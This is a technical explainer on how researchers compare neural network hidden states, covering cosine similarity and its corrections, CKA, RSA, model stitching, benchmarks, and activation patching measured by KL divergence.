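The best-known early measurements are in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which averaged the cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in each layer of ELMo, GPT-2 and BERT. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer. Other cosines from the same layer have to be compared with this average. For example, if a word's states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, we would conclude that context hardly changes the word's state if random words average 0, but that context changes it a great deal if they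 average 0.99, because the word is then less similar to itself in another sentence than to a random word.

Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline, the average score of random pairs in the same layer, from each raw score. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, also divides the result by 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.90, a raw score of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.5. This adjustment makes scores from different layers and models easier to compare. It can't change which of two pairs in the same layer scores higher, so it helps only if raw cosine already ranked them correctly.

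### A few very large coordinates

A few coordinates often produce most of the cosine similarity. Take a = (20, 1, 2, −1) and b = (20, 2, −1, 0). Their last three entries are orthogonal, with a dot product of 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. But both vectors start with 20, so the full dot product is 400 and the cosine is 400/√(406 × 405), or about 0.99. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), a paper on image models, gives the general result that the directions of two vectors converge as their shared entry grows.

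A shared entry doesn't have to be enormous to produce a high cosine similarity. If two perpendicular vectors each have 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, each vector has a length of 64. Giving both an additional entry of 192 raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 192²/(192² + 64²) = 0.9. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the largest in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40.

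In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call such coordinates rogue dimensions. They split the cosine of two vectors u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%.

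A large entry distorts cosine similarity less if it is the same in every state. If its value is C and the remaining parts of two states are u and v, the cosine is approximately 1 − |u − v|²/(2C²) when C is large. For a and b this gives 1 − 11/800, again about 0.99. All scores are just below 1, but their order still follows the Euclidean distance between the remaining parts. If the large entry varies from state to state, its variation determines which pairs score as similar.

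Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity and recomputing the cosines. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was deleted and 23% after three were. A few coordinates therefore largely determined which pairs ranked as most similar.

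The average cosine between hidden states doesn't distinguish a large entry that stays constant across states from one that varies. Holmström and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. But in the layers they examined, two principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along them) covered 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while it took 3,477 to cover the same share in OPT-6.7B.

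Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which researchers seldom want to measure.

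*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to make outlier coordinates unnecessary in two small language models by adding a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models rebuilt the outliers inside that channel, which suggests that they serve some function. But a coordinate that matters to the network's internal workings can still be a poor guide to whether two states have similar content.

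### Frequent words

Subtracting one baseline per layer assumes that unrelated pairs score about the same whatever the words are. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, showed that this assumption fails for frequent words. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, where experts had labelled whether the word meant the same thing in both. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors and predicted "same meaning" if it was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data.

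For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while the cosine rule classified only 25% that way. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the number of senses a word has. One likely cause is that frequent words occur in more varied contexts, so their states spread over a larger region. Across 39,621 words, frequency correlated at 0.62 with the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of a word's states. Correcting for frequency by adding it to a regression that predicts human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

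Text length can also distort cosine similarity. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming language's similarity to English correlated with the average length of its code samples, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.96. A baseline of random pairs would not control for this, so the comparison pairs should match the pairs of interest in length and word frequency.

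### When ranks work better than cosine

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) asked when another simple measure beats cosine. The study compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders (models that turn a text into one vector), using seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. Ten of the encoders had been fine-tuned to give texts with similar meanings vectors with a high cosine. The other nine, including GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, had no such training, and Parupudi represented each text by either the average of its token vectors or the last one. Parupudi scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with the labels, which compares how the two rank the sentence pairs.

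Parupudi sorted the encoders by the share of total variance in their single most variable coordinate. In the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001. In the nine where it was higher, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055, and a measure that compares only the rank order of the entries beat it by 0.053. Across all 19, the rank correlation between the variance share and the size of the gain was 0.86. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

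To test whether the dominant directions were responsible, Parupudi removed the top ten principal components. In the nine crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. This still isn't a clean causal test, because removing the top components also removes whatever else varies along them.

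Results differ much more between the two groups of encoders than between measures. Cosine reached 0.602 on the well-spread encoders, most of which were fine-tuned for similarity. Switching from cosine to a rank-based measure closes a small part of the gap between the groups.

Training a model for cosine similarity usually spreads its vectors out, but E5-Mistral's are still crowded after such training, and multilingual BERT's are well spread without it. Cosine works well in both E5-large, where random pairs average 0.696, and all-MiniLM-L6, where they average 0.018, so a low average isn't necessary for it to work. The study used short, mostly English texts and one vector per text, so its numbers don't carry over directly to single-token states in the middle of a model. But those states weren't trained for cosine, which makes them closer to the untuned encoders than to the fine-tuned ones.

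### What each correction assumes

Suppose that states average (20, 0, 0, 0), and that their entries vary independently with standard deviations of 6, 1, 1 and 1. Two of them are (26, 1, 2, −1) and (14, 2, −1, 0). The corrections in common use give very different answers for this one pair:

| Correction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Subtract the mean | −0.87 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top component | 0 |
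| Whiten | −0.15 |
| Compare ranks | 0.40 |

Subtracting the mean treats whatever all the states share as uninformative. This removes a constant offset but leaves the first entries at 6 and −6, which still dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel similarly found that centring did little to bring cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The result also depends on the sample. If every text in it is French, subtraction removes much of what the states share because the texts are French. If the sample has only two states, subtraction always gives a cosine of −1, because the mean lies halfway between them.

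Removing the top components goes further and assumes that the directions of greatest variation are noise. That assumption failed in Parupudi's well-spread encoders, where removing ten components lowered cosine's correlation with the labels by 0.014. Researchers must also choose how many components to remove. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, the last layer of RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) still matched human ratings poorly, but removing just one worked better.

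A direction's variance is a poor guide to how much information it holds. Holmström and colleagues found that in models like Qwen3-8B, much of the information about a text's language lies outside the highest-variance directions. Removing those directions exposes this information, while a method that keeps only those directions discards it.

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, even those in which the states hardly vary. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 states in general position in 4,096 dimensions, whitening within the directions they span gives every pair the same cosine, −1/999. Standardising is a simpler version that divides each entry by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between entries. Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardising brought similarities closest to human ratings, except in the early layers of BERT.

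Another option is to replace each entry with its rank before comparing two hidden states, which doesn't require a sample of other states. An entry of 8,000 then counts only as the largest entry. It has little influence in a real hidden state, which has thousands of entries, but still matters in a vector of four. Ranking discards how much larger one entry is than another.

Using ranks or standardising entries also loses an advantage of cosine similarity. Rotating an RMSNorm model's residual stream preserves cosines but changes the entries' ranks and standard deviations, so these methods could identify different states as similar in two equivalent copies of a model.

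### Evidence that cosine tracks meaning

After a correction, cosines between hidden states agree with some of what models do. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models' hidden states with the models' own word associations. For each of 5,000 common nouns, the model picked the two most closely related words from 16 other nouns at a time. Over 313 such trials per noun, each noun was paired with every other exactly once. In a second task, the model named five associations of its own, 126 times per noun.

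The researchers counted two nouns as similar in behaviour if they drew similar responses, and as similar in the hidden states if their mean-centred states had a high cosine. They correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs of nouns, a method called representational similarity analysis. Averaged over models, layers and prompts, the correlation was 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for the free associations. The free associations probably scored lower partly because they range over so many words that two nouns rarely share responses.

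A correlation of 0.43 is clearly above chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Agreement on close neighbours was weaker, with only about one in five of a noun's five nearest neighbours by cosine also among its five nearest by forced choice. The correlation also varied with the setting. It was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B when its states came from the forced-choice prompt, but 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers averaged each noun's states over 50 ordinary sentences. Centring raised the explained variance from 50% to 59% in a regression that predicted the hidden-state cosines from the forced choices, the free associations and other word similarities.

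All of this evidence is correlational, but *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) adds an intervention. The researchers looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents negation, separately for English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. After zeroing the dominant coordinates in Google's Gemma models, they found cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 between the four languages' directions. Adding the English direction to a model's states during translation switched the translation from affirmative to negative in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language. Subtracting the direction removed a negation in 77% to 99% of cases. Random directions typically had no effect. Both the cosines and the changes in behaviour are evidence that the languages share a representation of "not", and the changes in behaviour are the stronger evidence.

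### Distances along a concept

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain how cosine similarity could encode the structure of a concept. Some concepts, such as date or colour, have many values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own unit vector and that the vectors change continuously with the value. The vectors for the dates in a year then form a closed loop, which is an example of what they call a representation manifold.

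They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Since a vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, g(0) = 1, and for small distances the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative. The squared Euclidean distance between the two unit vectors is then about −2g′(0)d², so each short step along the loop is about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the paper's theorem that the length of every path on the manifold is the same constant multiple of the length of the matching path in the concept. The cosines between close neighbours are therefore enough to recover distances between far-apart values, up to the choice of unit.

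The researchers tested this on dates and colours in an OpenAI embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between pairs of vectors along these links. For dates, route length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between the two dates, treating the year as a circle. The fit was weaker for colours.

The years lay along the curve in almost perfect chronological order, but the distances between them didn't match the number of years separating them. The distances did match differences in the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about four times as long as the one from 1909 to 1919. GPT-2, released in 2019, may plausibly separate recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed,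 so the fit is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.99 would normally be.

The theory supports using cosine only between close neighbours, and only on the part of a hidden state that represents one concept. For distant dates, the cosines no longer matched the calendar. To isolate the part that represents one concept, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder for years and kept only the first few principal components for dates and colours. A cosine between whole hidden states reflects both the date and everything else the states represent.

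### Cosine as a sum over independent axes

One way to separate this mixture is to measure how much each of many meaningful axes contributes to a cosine. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, centre and whiten the vectors, then apply independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates them so that their coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. They name each axis after the words that score highest on it. Once each vector is scaled to length 1, the cosine of two words is the sum of the products of their coordinates over all axes.

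In GloVe, an older set of 300-dimensional word vectors with one fixed vector per word, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 after this treatment. The words score 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis that the researchers call "spectrum", so that axis contributes 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296 to the cosine. An axis for chemistry adds 0.030. "Ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" have a cosine of 0.260, of which 0.155 comes from an axis for space. "Ultraviolet" resembles the two words for different reasons, which the cosines alone don't show.

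Random coordinates would have a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, so a score of 0.535 is far outside the usual range. But only the spectrum and chemistry axes pass the researchers' significance test for "ultraviolet" and "light". These two axes explain about two thirds of the cosine. The remaining 0.159 is unexplained and spread over the other 298 axes, none of which stands out from chance.

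ICA found over 100 matching axes across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the small model Pythia-160m, so the axes aren't specific to one set of vectors. However, the sum over these axes explains the cosine similarity of the centred and whitened vectors, which can differ greatly from that of the raw vectors.

### What to report with a cosine score

A report of the cosine similarity between two hidden states needs to include at least the layer, the token position, the baseline similarity for unrelated pairs, and any correction applied.

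The baseline cosine similarity can change from 0.6 to almost 1 between layers of the same model. It can also vary by position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between states at the first position, compared with 0.623 elsewhere.

Cosine similarity can also depend on how researchers combine several positions into one vector, so they should report the method. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example from Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten unrelated sentences, the final running states had cosines of about 0.9999, while the averages of the same network's token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453.

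The baseline should come from the same layer and position as the score, with the same correction, and should include the spread as well as the average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) does this in a search for layers in Llama that partly undo what the previous layer added. It compares the updates that neighbouring layers make to the residual stream and counts a cosine below −0.1 as a correction. Between updates at different tokens, the average cosine was −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1, though close to zero, is about three standard deviations below the average for unrelated updates.

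## Comparing whole layers and whole networks

Cosine similarity requires two vectors with the same number of entries and the same axes. States from different networks often have different numbers of entries, in which case they have no dot product. Even when the number of entries matches, two networks with the same design but trained from different random weights can represent the same property on different axes. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that feeding one network's states directly into the other's later layers does not work even if the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

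In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) run the same inputs through two networks, measure how similar the states for each pair of inputs are within each network, and compare the two resulting tables. This way they never have to compare a state from one network directly with a state from the other. Each table has one row and one column per input, so the tables are the same size even if the two networks' states contain different numbers of values.

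### Comparing patterns of similarity

Suppose three networks give these states for four words:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| cats | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| car | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| cars | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |

Network A separates animals from vehicles with its first number and singular from plural with its second. Network B makes only the first distinction, and network C makes only the second.

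Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of states within each network, then compares how the two networks rank the pairs by distance. In A, the closest pairs are cat–cats and car–cars, at distance 2, followed by cat–car and cats–cars at 4, and the remaining two at about 4.47. In B, cat–cats and car–cars are at distance 0 and the other four pairs are at 2. The rank correlation is 0.87 between A and B, and 0 between A and C.

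Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be the matrix of one layer's states, with one row per input, and Y the matrix for the other layer. After subtracting the average state from each, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1.

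In the example, the averages are already zero. The row for "cat" is 5, 3, −3, −5 in A's table and 1, 1, −1, −1 in B's. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 16. The other three rows also give 16 each, for a total of 64. A's table has length √272, or about 16.5, and B's has length 4, so the CKA is 64/(16.5 × 4) = 0.97. For A and C, the total is only 16 and the CKA is 0.24.

B and C each capture exactly one of A's two distinctions, but their CKA scores are far apart. CKA weights each direction by how much the states vary along it, and A's first number has four times the variance of its second.

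### What the measures ignore

RSA and CKA scores don't change when we rotate, reflect or uniformly scale the hidden states or reorder their entries, but they can change when we stretch the states along one axis. If we multiply A's second number by 4 and divide the next layer's matching weights by 4, A's outputs stay the same, but its CKA with B falls to 0.24 and its CKA with C rises to 0.97.

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the directions in two layers along which the inputs' values correlate most strongly. Its score stays the same when any invertible linear map is applied to either layer, including one that stretches the states. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property fails to distinguish between layers when states have at least as many numbers as there are inputs. For example, if a layer gives four inputs linearly independent states,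 an invertible linear map can turn those states into any other linearly independent set of four, so all such layers get the same score.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also argues that a similarity measure should register when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. It gives two reasons: gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. The paper tested the measures on ten image classifiers of the same design by checking whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, and CCA at most 10.6%.

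This shows that variance helps identify layers, but high-variance directions may have little effect on the output. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer hardly affect its predictions. Results on the layer test also depend on the architecture. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found that CKA matched 96% of layers between convolutional networks but only 35% between small vision transformers.

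In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) tested how CKA changes when neurons are rescaled without affecting a network's outputs. He multiplied each neuron's output by a random factor between 0 and 2 in three large image classifiers, then adjusted the weights so that the networks' outputs stayed the same. Across 25,000 images, the CKA between the original and rescaled states in the last hidden layer was 0.90 to 0.94. It was 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures and 0.01 to 0.06 between a trained network and an untrained one. The rescaled copies scored far higher than the other pairs, but a score of 0.92 can still come from two networks that compute the same function.

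Armenta concludes that hidden states depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates as well as on the network, and proposes comparing "knowledge matrices" instead. For a ReLU network and one input, this matrix has a row for each class and a column for each number in the input, plus one column for the network's biases (the constants it adds). Each entry is its column's contribution to the class's score, and each row adds up to that score. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function around an input have the same matrix at that input, for almost every input.

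However, the matrix can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function through different intermediate steps, and people often study hidden states to learn about those steps. The matrix also isn't always more useful in practice. When Armenta tried to detect images altered to fool a classifier, five of six detectors worked better with ordinary hidden states than with the matrix. He did not test the matrix on transformers.

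### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's states. Researchers freeze two trained networks and connect the first layers of one, the sender, to the last layers of the other, the receiver, through a small trainable layer called the stitch. The stitch is usually a single linear map with an offset, applied at every position. They train only the stitch, typically on the receiver's task, and then test the combined network on new inputs. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the intact receiver.

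Bansal and colleagues prefer model stitching to CKA partly because the penalty is easier to interpret. A penalty of 3% means that replacing the receiver's first layers lowers its accuracy by three percentage points, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has no such clear meaning.

Stitching and CKA can disagree in both directions. Suppose network A's later layers choose between "is" and "are" using only the second number in A's state. A stitch that turns C's state c into (0, c) lets those layers choose correctly every time, even though the CKA between A and C is 0.24. B has a CKA of 0.97 with A, but no stitch from B can do this, because B gives "cat" and "cats" the same state.

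Bansal and colleagues found the first kind of disagreement in real networks. They compared an image classifier trained on labels with one whose hidden layers had learned from unlabelled images. The CKA between matching layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training samples could also be stitched at every layer with almost no loss.

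Stitching can also show that one set of states is better than another, which a symmetric measure like CKA can't. In one experiment, attaching the first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images to the later layers of one trained on 10,000 produced a network that was more accurate than the second one on its own.

### When the stitch does the work

To check whether the stitch was learning the task itself, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so a linear stitch can't make arbitrary states useful.

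A stitching layer, which is trained to feed one network's hidden states into another, can do more than translate between them. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that it could often connect the first network's late layers to much earlier layers of the second with high accuracy. They suggested that the stitching layer was producing states unlike those the second network normally receives, but which happened to work anyway.

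Balogh and Jelasity tested stitching within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. Stitches trained on the task identified the correct layer only 64% of the time in convolutional networks and 24% in vision transformers, while CKA did so every time. They attribute these failures to the training, which rewards any state that yields the right answer, even one that is unusual for the receiver. They propose direct matching, which fits the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own states and ignores the task. Scored by how closely it reproduces those states, direct matching identified every layer within a network and 92.5% of corresponding layers between convolutional networks.

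The most damaging experiments are in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025). They trained a sender to recognise patches of plain colour and a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then assigned each colour to a digit, and trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the intact receiver on digits, even though the patches contained no shapes.

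They also tested a stitch without a sending network. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise around it, and fed the resulting clusters through the stitch into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the later layers, accuracy on these clusters reached 100%, compared with the classifier's 76% on real photographs. In another case, the states of an image classifier worked in the last layer of a network trained on birdsong.

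Smith and colleagues explain this by clustering. If a sender's states form one tight group per class, the stitch only has to move each group to a place where the receiver gives the right label. In a space with many dimensions, a linear map with an offset can send ten cluster centres almost anywhere, for the same reason CCA fails on small samples. Successful stitching then shows that the sender separates the classes, but not how. When they made the clusters noisier, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts. They concede that training the stitch on a task other than the receiver's departs from the original method, but a colour-based sender also passed in the original setting, on images where colour and digit always went together.

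Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to fix stitching. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until its state in the sender nearly matches the image's. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs to reproduce the receiver's own response to them, then test it on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on something the sender doesn't use, it responds differently to the artificial input than to the original image, and the stitch learns the wrong translation. In their experiments with image classifiers, this method distinguished between networks that relied on different cues but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar.

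### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares 24 similarity measures, including CKA, RSA and two versions of CCA, but not stitching. In two of its six tests, a good measure should give lower similarity scores to pairs of networks whose accuracy or predictions differ more. The other four tests use networks or layers that should differ by design. In one of these, a measure has to distinguish networks trained on data with a misleading shortcut that reveals the label from networks that couldn't rely on that shortcut.

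No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, its scores varied widely between tests. On BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, CKA scored 0.96 out of 1 at ordering pairs of layers by how far apart they were, but only 0.38 at separating models by their use of shortcuts. Three measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours scored 0.64 on that test. For one image model, CKA scored 1.00 on the shortcut test.

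Klabunde and colleagues still recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models. Their evidence comes from BERT, its variant ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned as classifiers. They examined only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test, so the ranking may not hold for the middle layers of a large chat model.

### Whether two networks use the same algorithm

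People often read a high similarity score as a sign that two networks solve a task in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (March 2026) work out when that inference is justified. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They measure similarity by the error in linearly predicting each network's states from the other's, rather than by CKA.

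Let d be that error and D the distance between the two sets of possible implementations, so that D = 0 means the interpretations are equivalent. Under their assumptions,

(d − s)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s + 2ω

The term s accounts for both the difference between the networks' outputs and the error in predicting their states and outputs from each other. L limits how far a small change in a network's mechanism can move its states. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the mechanism from the states, and each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

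If d is 1, s is 0.2 and L is 1, then D is at least 0.4, so the networks must differ in their interpretations. The reverse inference is weaker, because D can be as large as κ₁ + κ₂ + s + 2ω even if d is 0. A vague interpretation, such as "it finds the right name", has many very different implementations and therefore a large κ, so similar states are weak evidence in that case.

Their practical test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, then checks whether a network's states are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks can't be told apart by their states. The researchers compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Pairs within a family averaged 0.73 for one family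 and 0.92 for the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different mechanisms for the task. But the researchers relied on those same studies to know which parts they could safely alter, so the test still required someone to have analysed the models first.

### The convergence claim

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different tasks and kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It extends what Bansal and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal states.

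Smith and colleagues object that successful stitching can't support the hypothesis, since photographs, birdsong and random clusters have no reality in common. They acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on geometric comparisons, which the stitching experiments don't refute. Other results suggest convergence is at most partial. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. GPT-2 and Pythia also appear to complete the sentence about John and Mary in different ways.

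### From layers to single states

A high CKA is good evidence that two layers arrange the tested inputs in much the same way along the directions in which each layer varies most. A low stitching penalty is good evidence that a simple map can turn one layer's states into states the other network can use for the task. Both measures provide little evidence about whether two particular states are alike.

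CKA is uninformative when computed on only two inputs. Centring always makes their states exact opposites, so any two networks that distinguish the inputs get a CKA of 1. With 25,000 inputs, there are more than 312 million pairs, and the similarity between the states in any one pair can change completely with almost no effect on the score. Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.97, but the states for "cat" and "cats" have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in A and 1 in B. A's later layers follow "cat" with "is" and "cats" with "are", but B's states don't distinguish the two words.

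## Replacing a hidden state and measuring the change in output

A researcher can test whether the difference between "cat" and "cats" affects network A's output by running A on "cat", overwriting its hidden state with the one for "cats", and checking whether "are" has replaced "is" as the likely next word. Neither CKA nor stitching shows whether the difference has this effect. Under the replacement test, two states are similar if the network's output stays nearly the same when one replaces the other.

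### Effect distance

In a language model, the researcher runs a text and records the output probabilities p. The researcher then runs the same text again, but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token position with a second state, and lets the remaining layers compute new probabilities q. This replacement is called activation patching. The second state usually comes from the same layer of a run on another text. The effect distance between the two states is the size of the change from p to q.

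The usual measure of that change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over all tokens i of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the swap is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the model originally gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and replacing the hidden state reverses these numbers. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats. If words occurred with the original probabilities, a model that predicted the reversed ones would have an average loss 1.76 nats higher than a model that predicted the original ones.

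"Distance" is a loose term here, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The divergence from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.51 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37. Putting the second state into the first text is also a different experiment from putting the first state into the second text. Anyone who needs a single number can average the two directions.

Unlike cosine similarity, effect distance doesn't depend on the network's internal coordinates. If a reparametrisation stretches the hidden states and the next layer undoes the stretch, that layer also undoes it for the inserted state. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example lead to outputs of 5 and 1 whether their cosine is 0, 0.98 or −0.98.

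### The small-change approximation

Running the remaining layers for every pair of states is expensive, and it doesn't show which directions matter. For small changes, a formula does.

Let δ be the change to the hidden state. Let J be a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the state, where each number is the rate at which that token's score rises as that entry rises. The scores then change by about s = Jδ. Softmax turns the new scores into probabilities qᵢ = pᵢe^(sᵢ)/Σⱼpⱼe^(sⱼ), and inserting these into the definition gives

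KL(p‖q) = ln(Σⱼ pⱼe^(sⱼ)) − Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ

For small s, eˢ is about 1 + s + s²/2, and ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ (Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ)²)

The expression in brackets is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. For a small change to a hidden state, the measured change in output is therefore half this variance. Raising every score by the same amount adds nothing to the measured change, and changing the scores of very improbable tokens adds almost nothing.

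To write this as a matrix product, let F be the matrix with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else. The variance is then sᵀFs, and since s = Jδ,

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

J describes how the rest of the network turns a change in the state into changes in the scores, and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the probabilities are to those changes. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses F to define distances between hidden states, on the grounds that two states can be close in Euclidean distance and still give very different token distributions.

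For example, a network might have a hidden state with two coordinates and two possible outputs. The first output's score is 4 times the first coordinate, and the second output's score is always 0. When the first coordinate is 0, the two outputs are equally likely. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate raises the first score by 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged. The score changes have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04. The KL divergence from the old output distribution to the new one is about half that variance, or 0.02 nats (the exact value is 0.0199). A step of any size along the second coordinate leaves the output unchanged.

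When the step is large, the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the change in output. Moving the first coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1.3 nats, but the formula gives 2. Moving it from 1 to −1 changes the output by 3.9 nats, because a 98% probability becomes 2%, but the formula gives less than 0.6. The formula extrapolates from the effect of small steps, and when the coordinate is 1, the probability is so close to 100% that small steps hardly change it.

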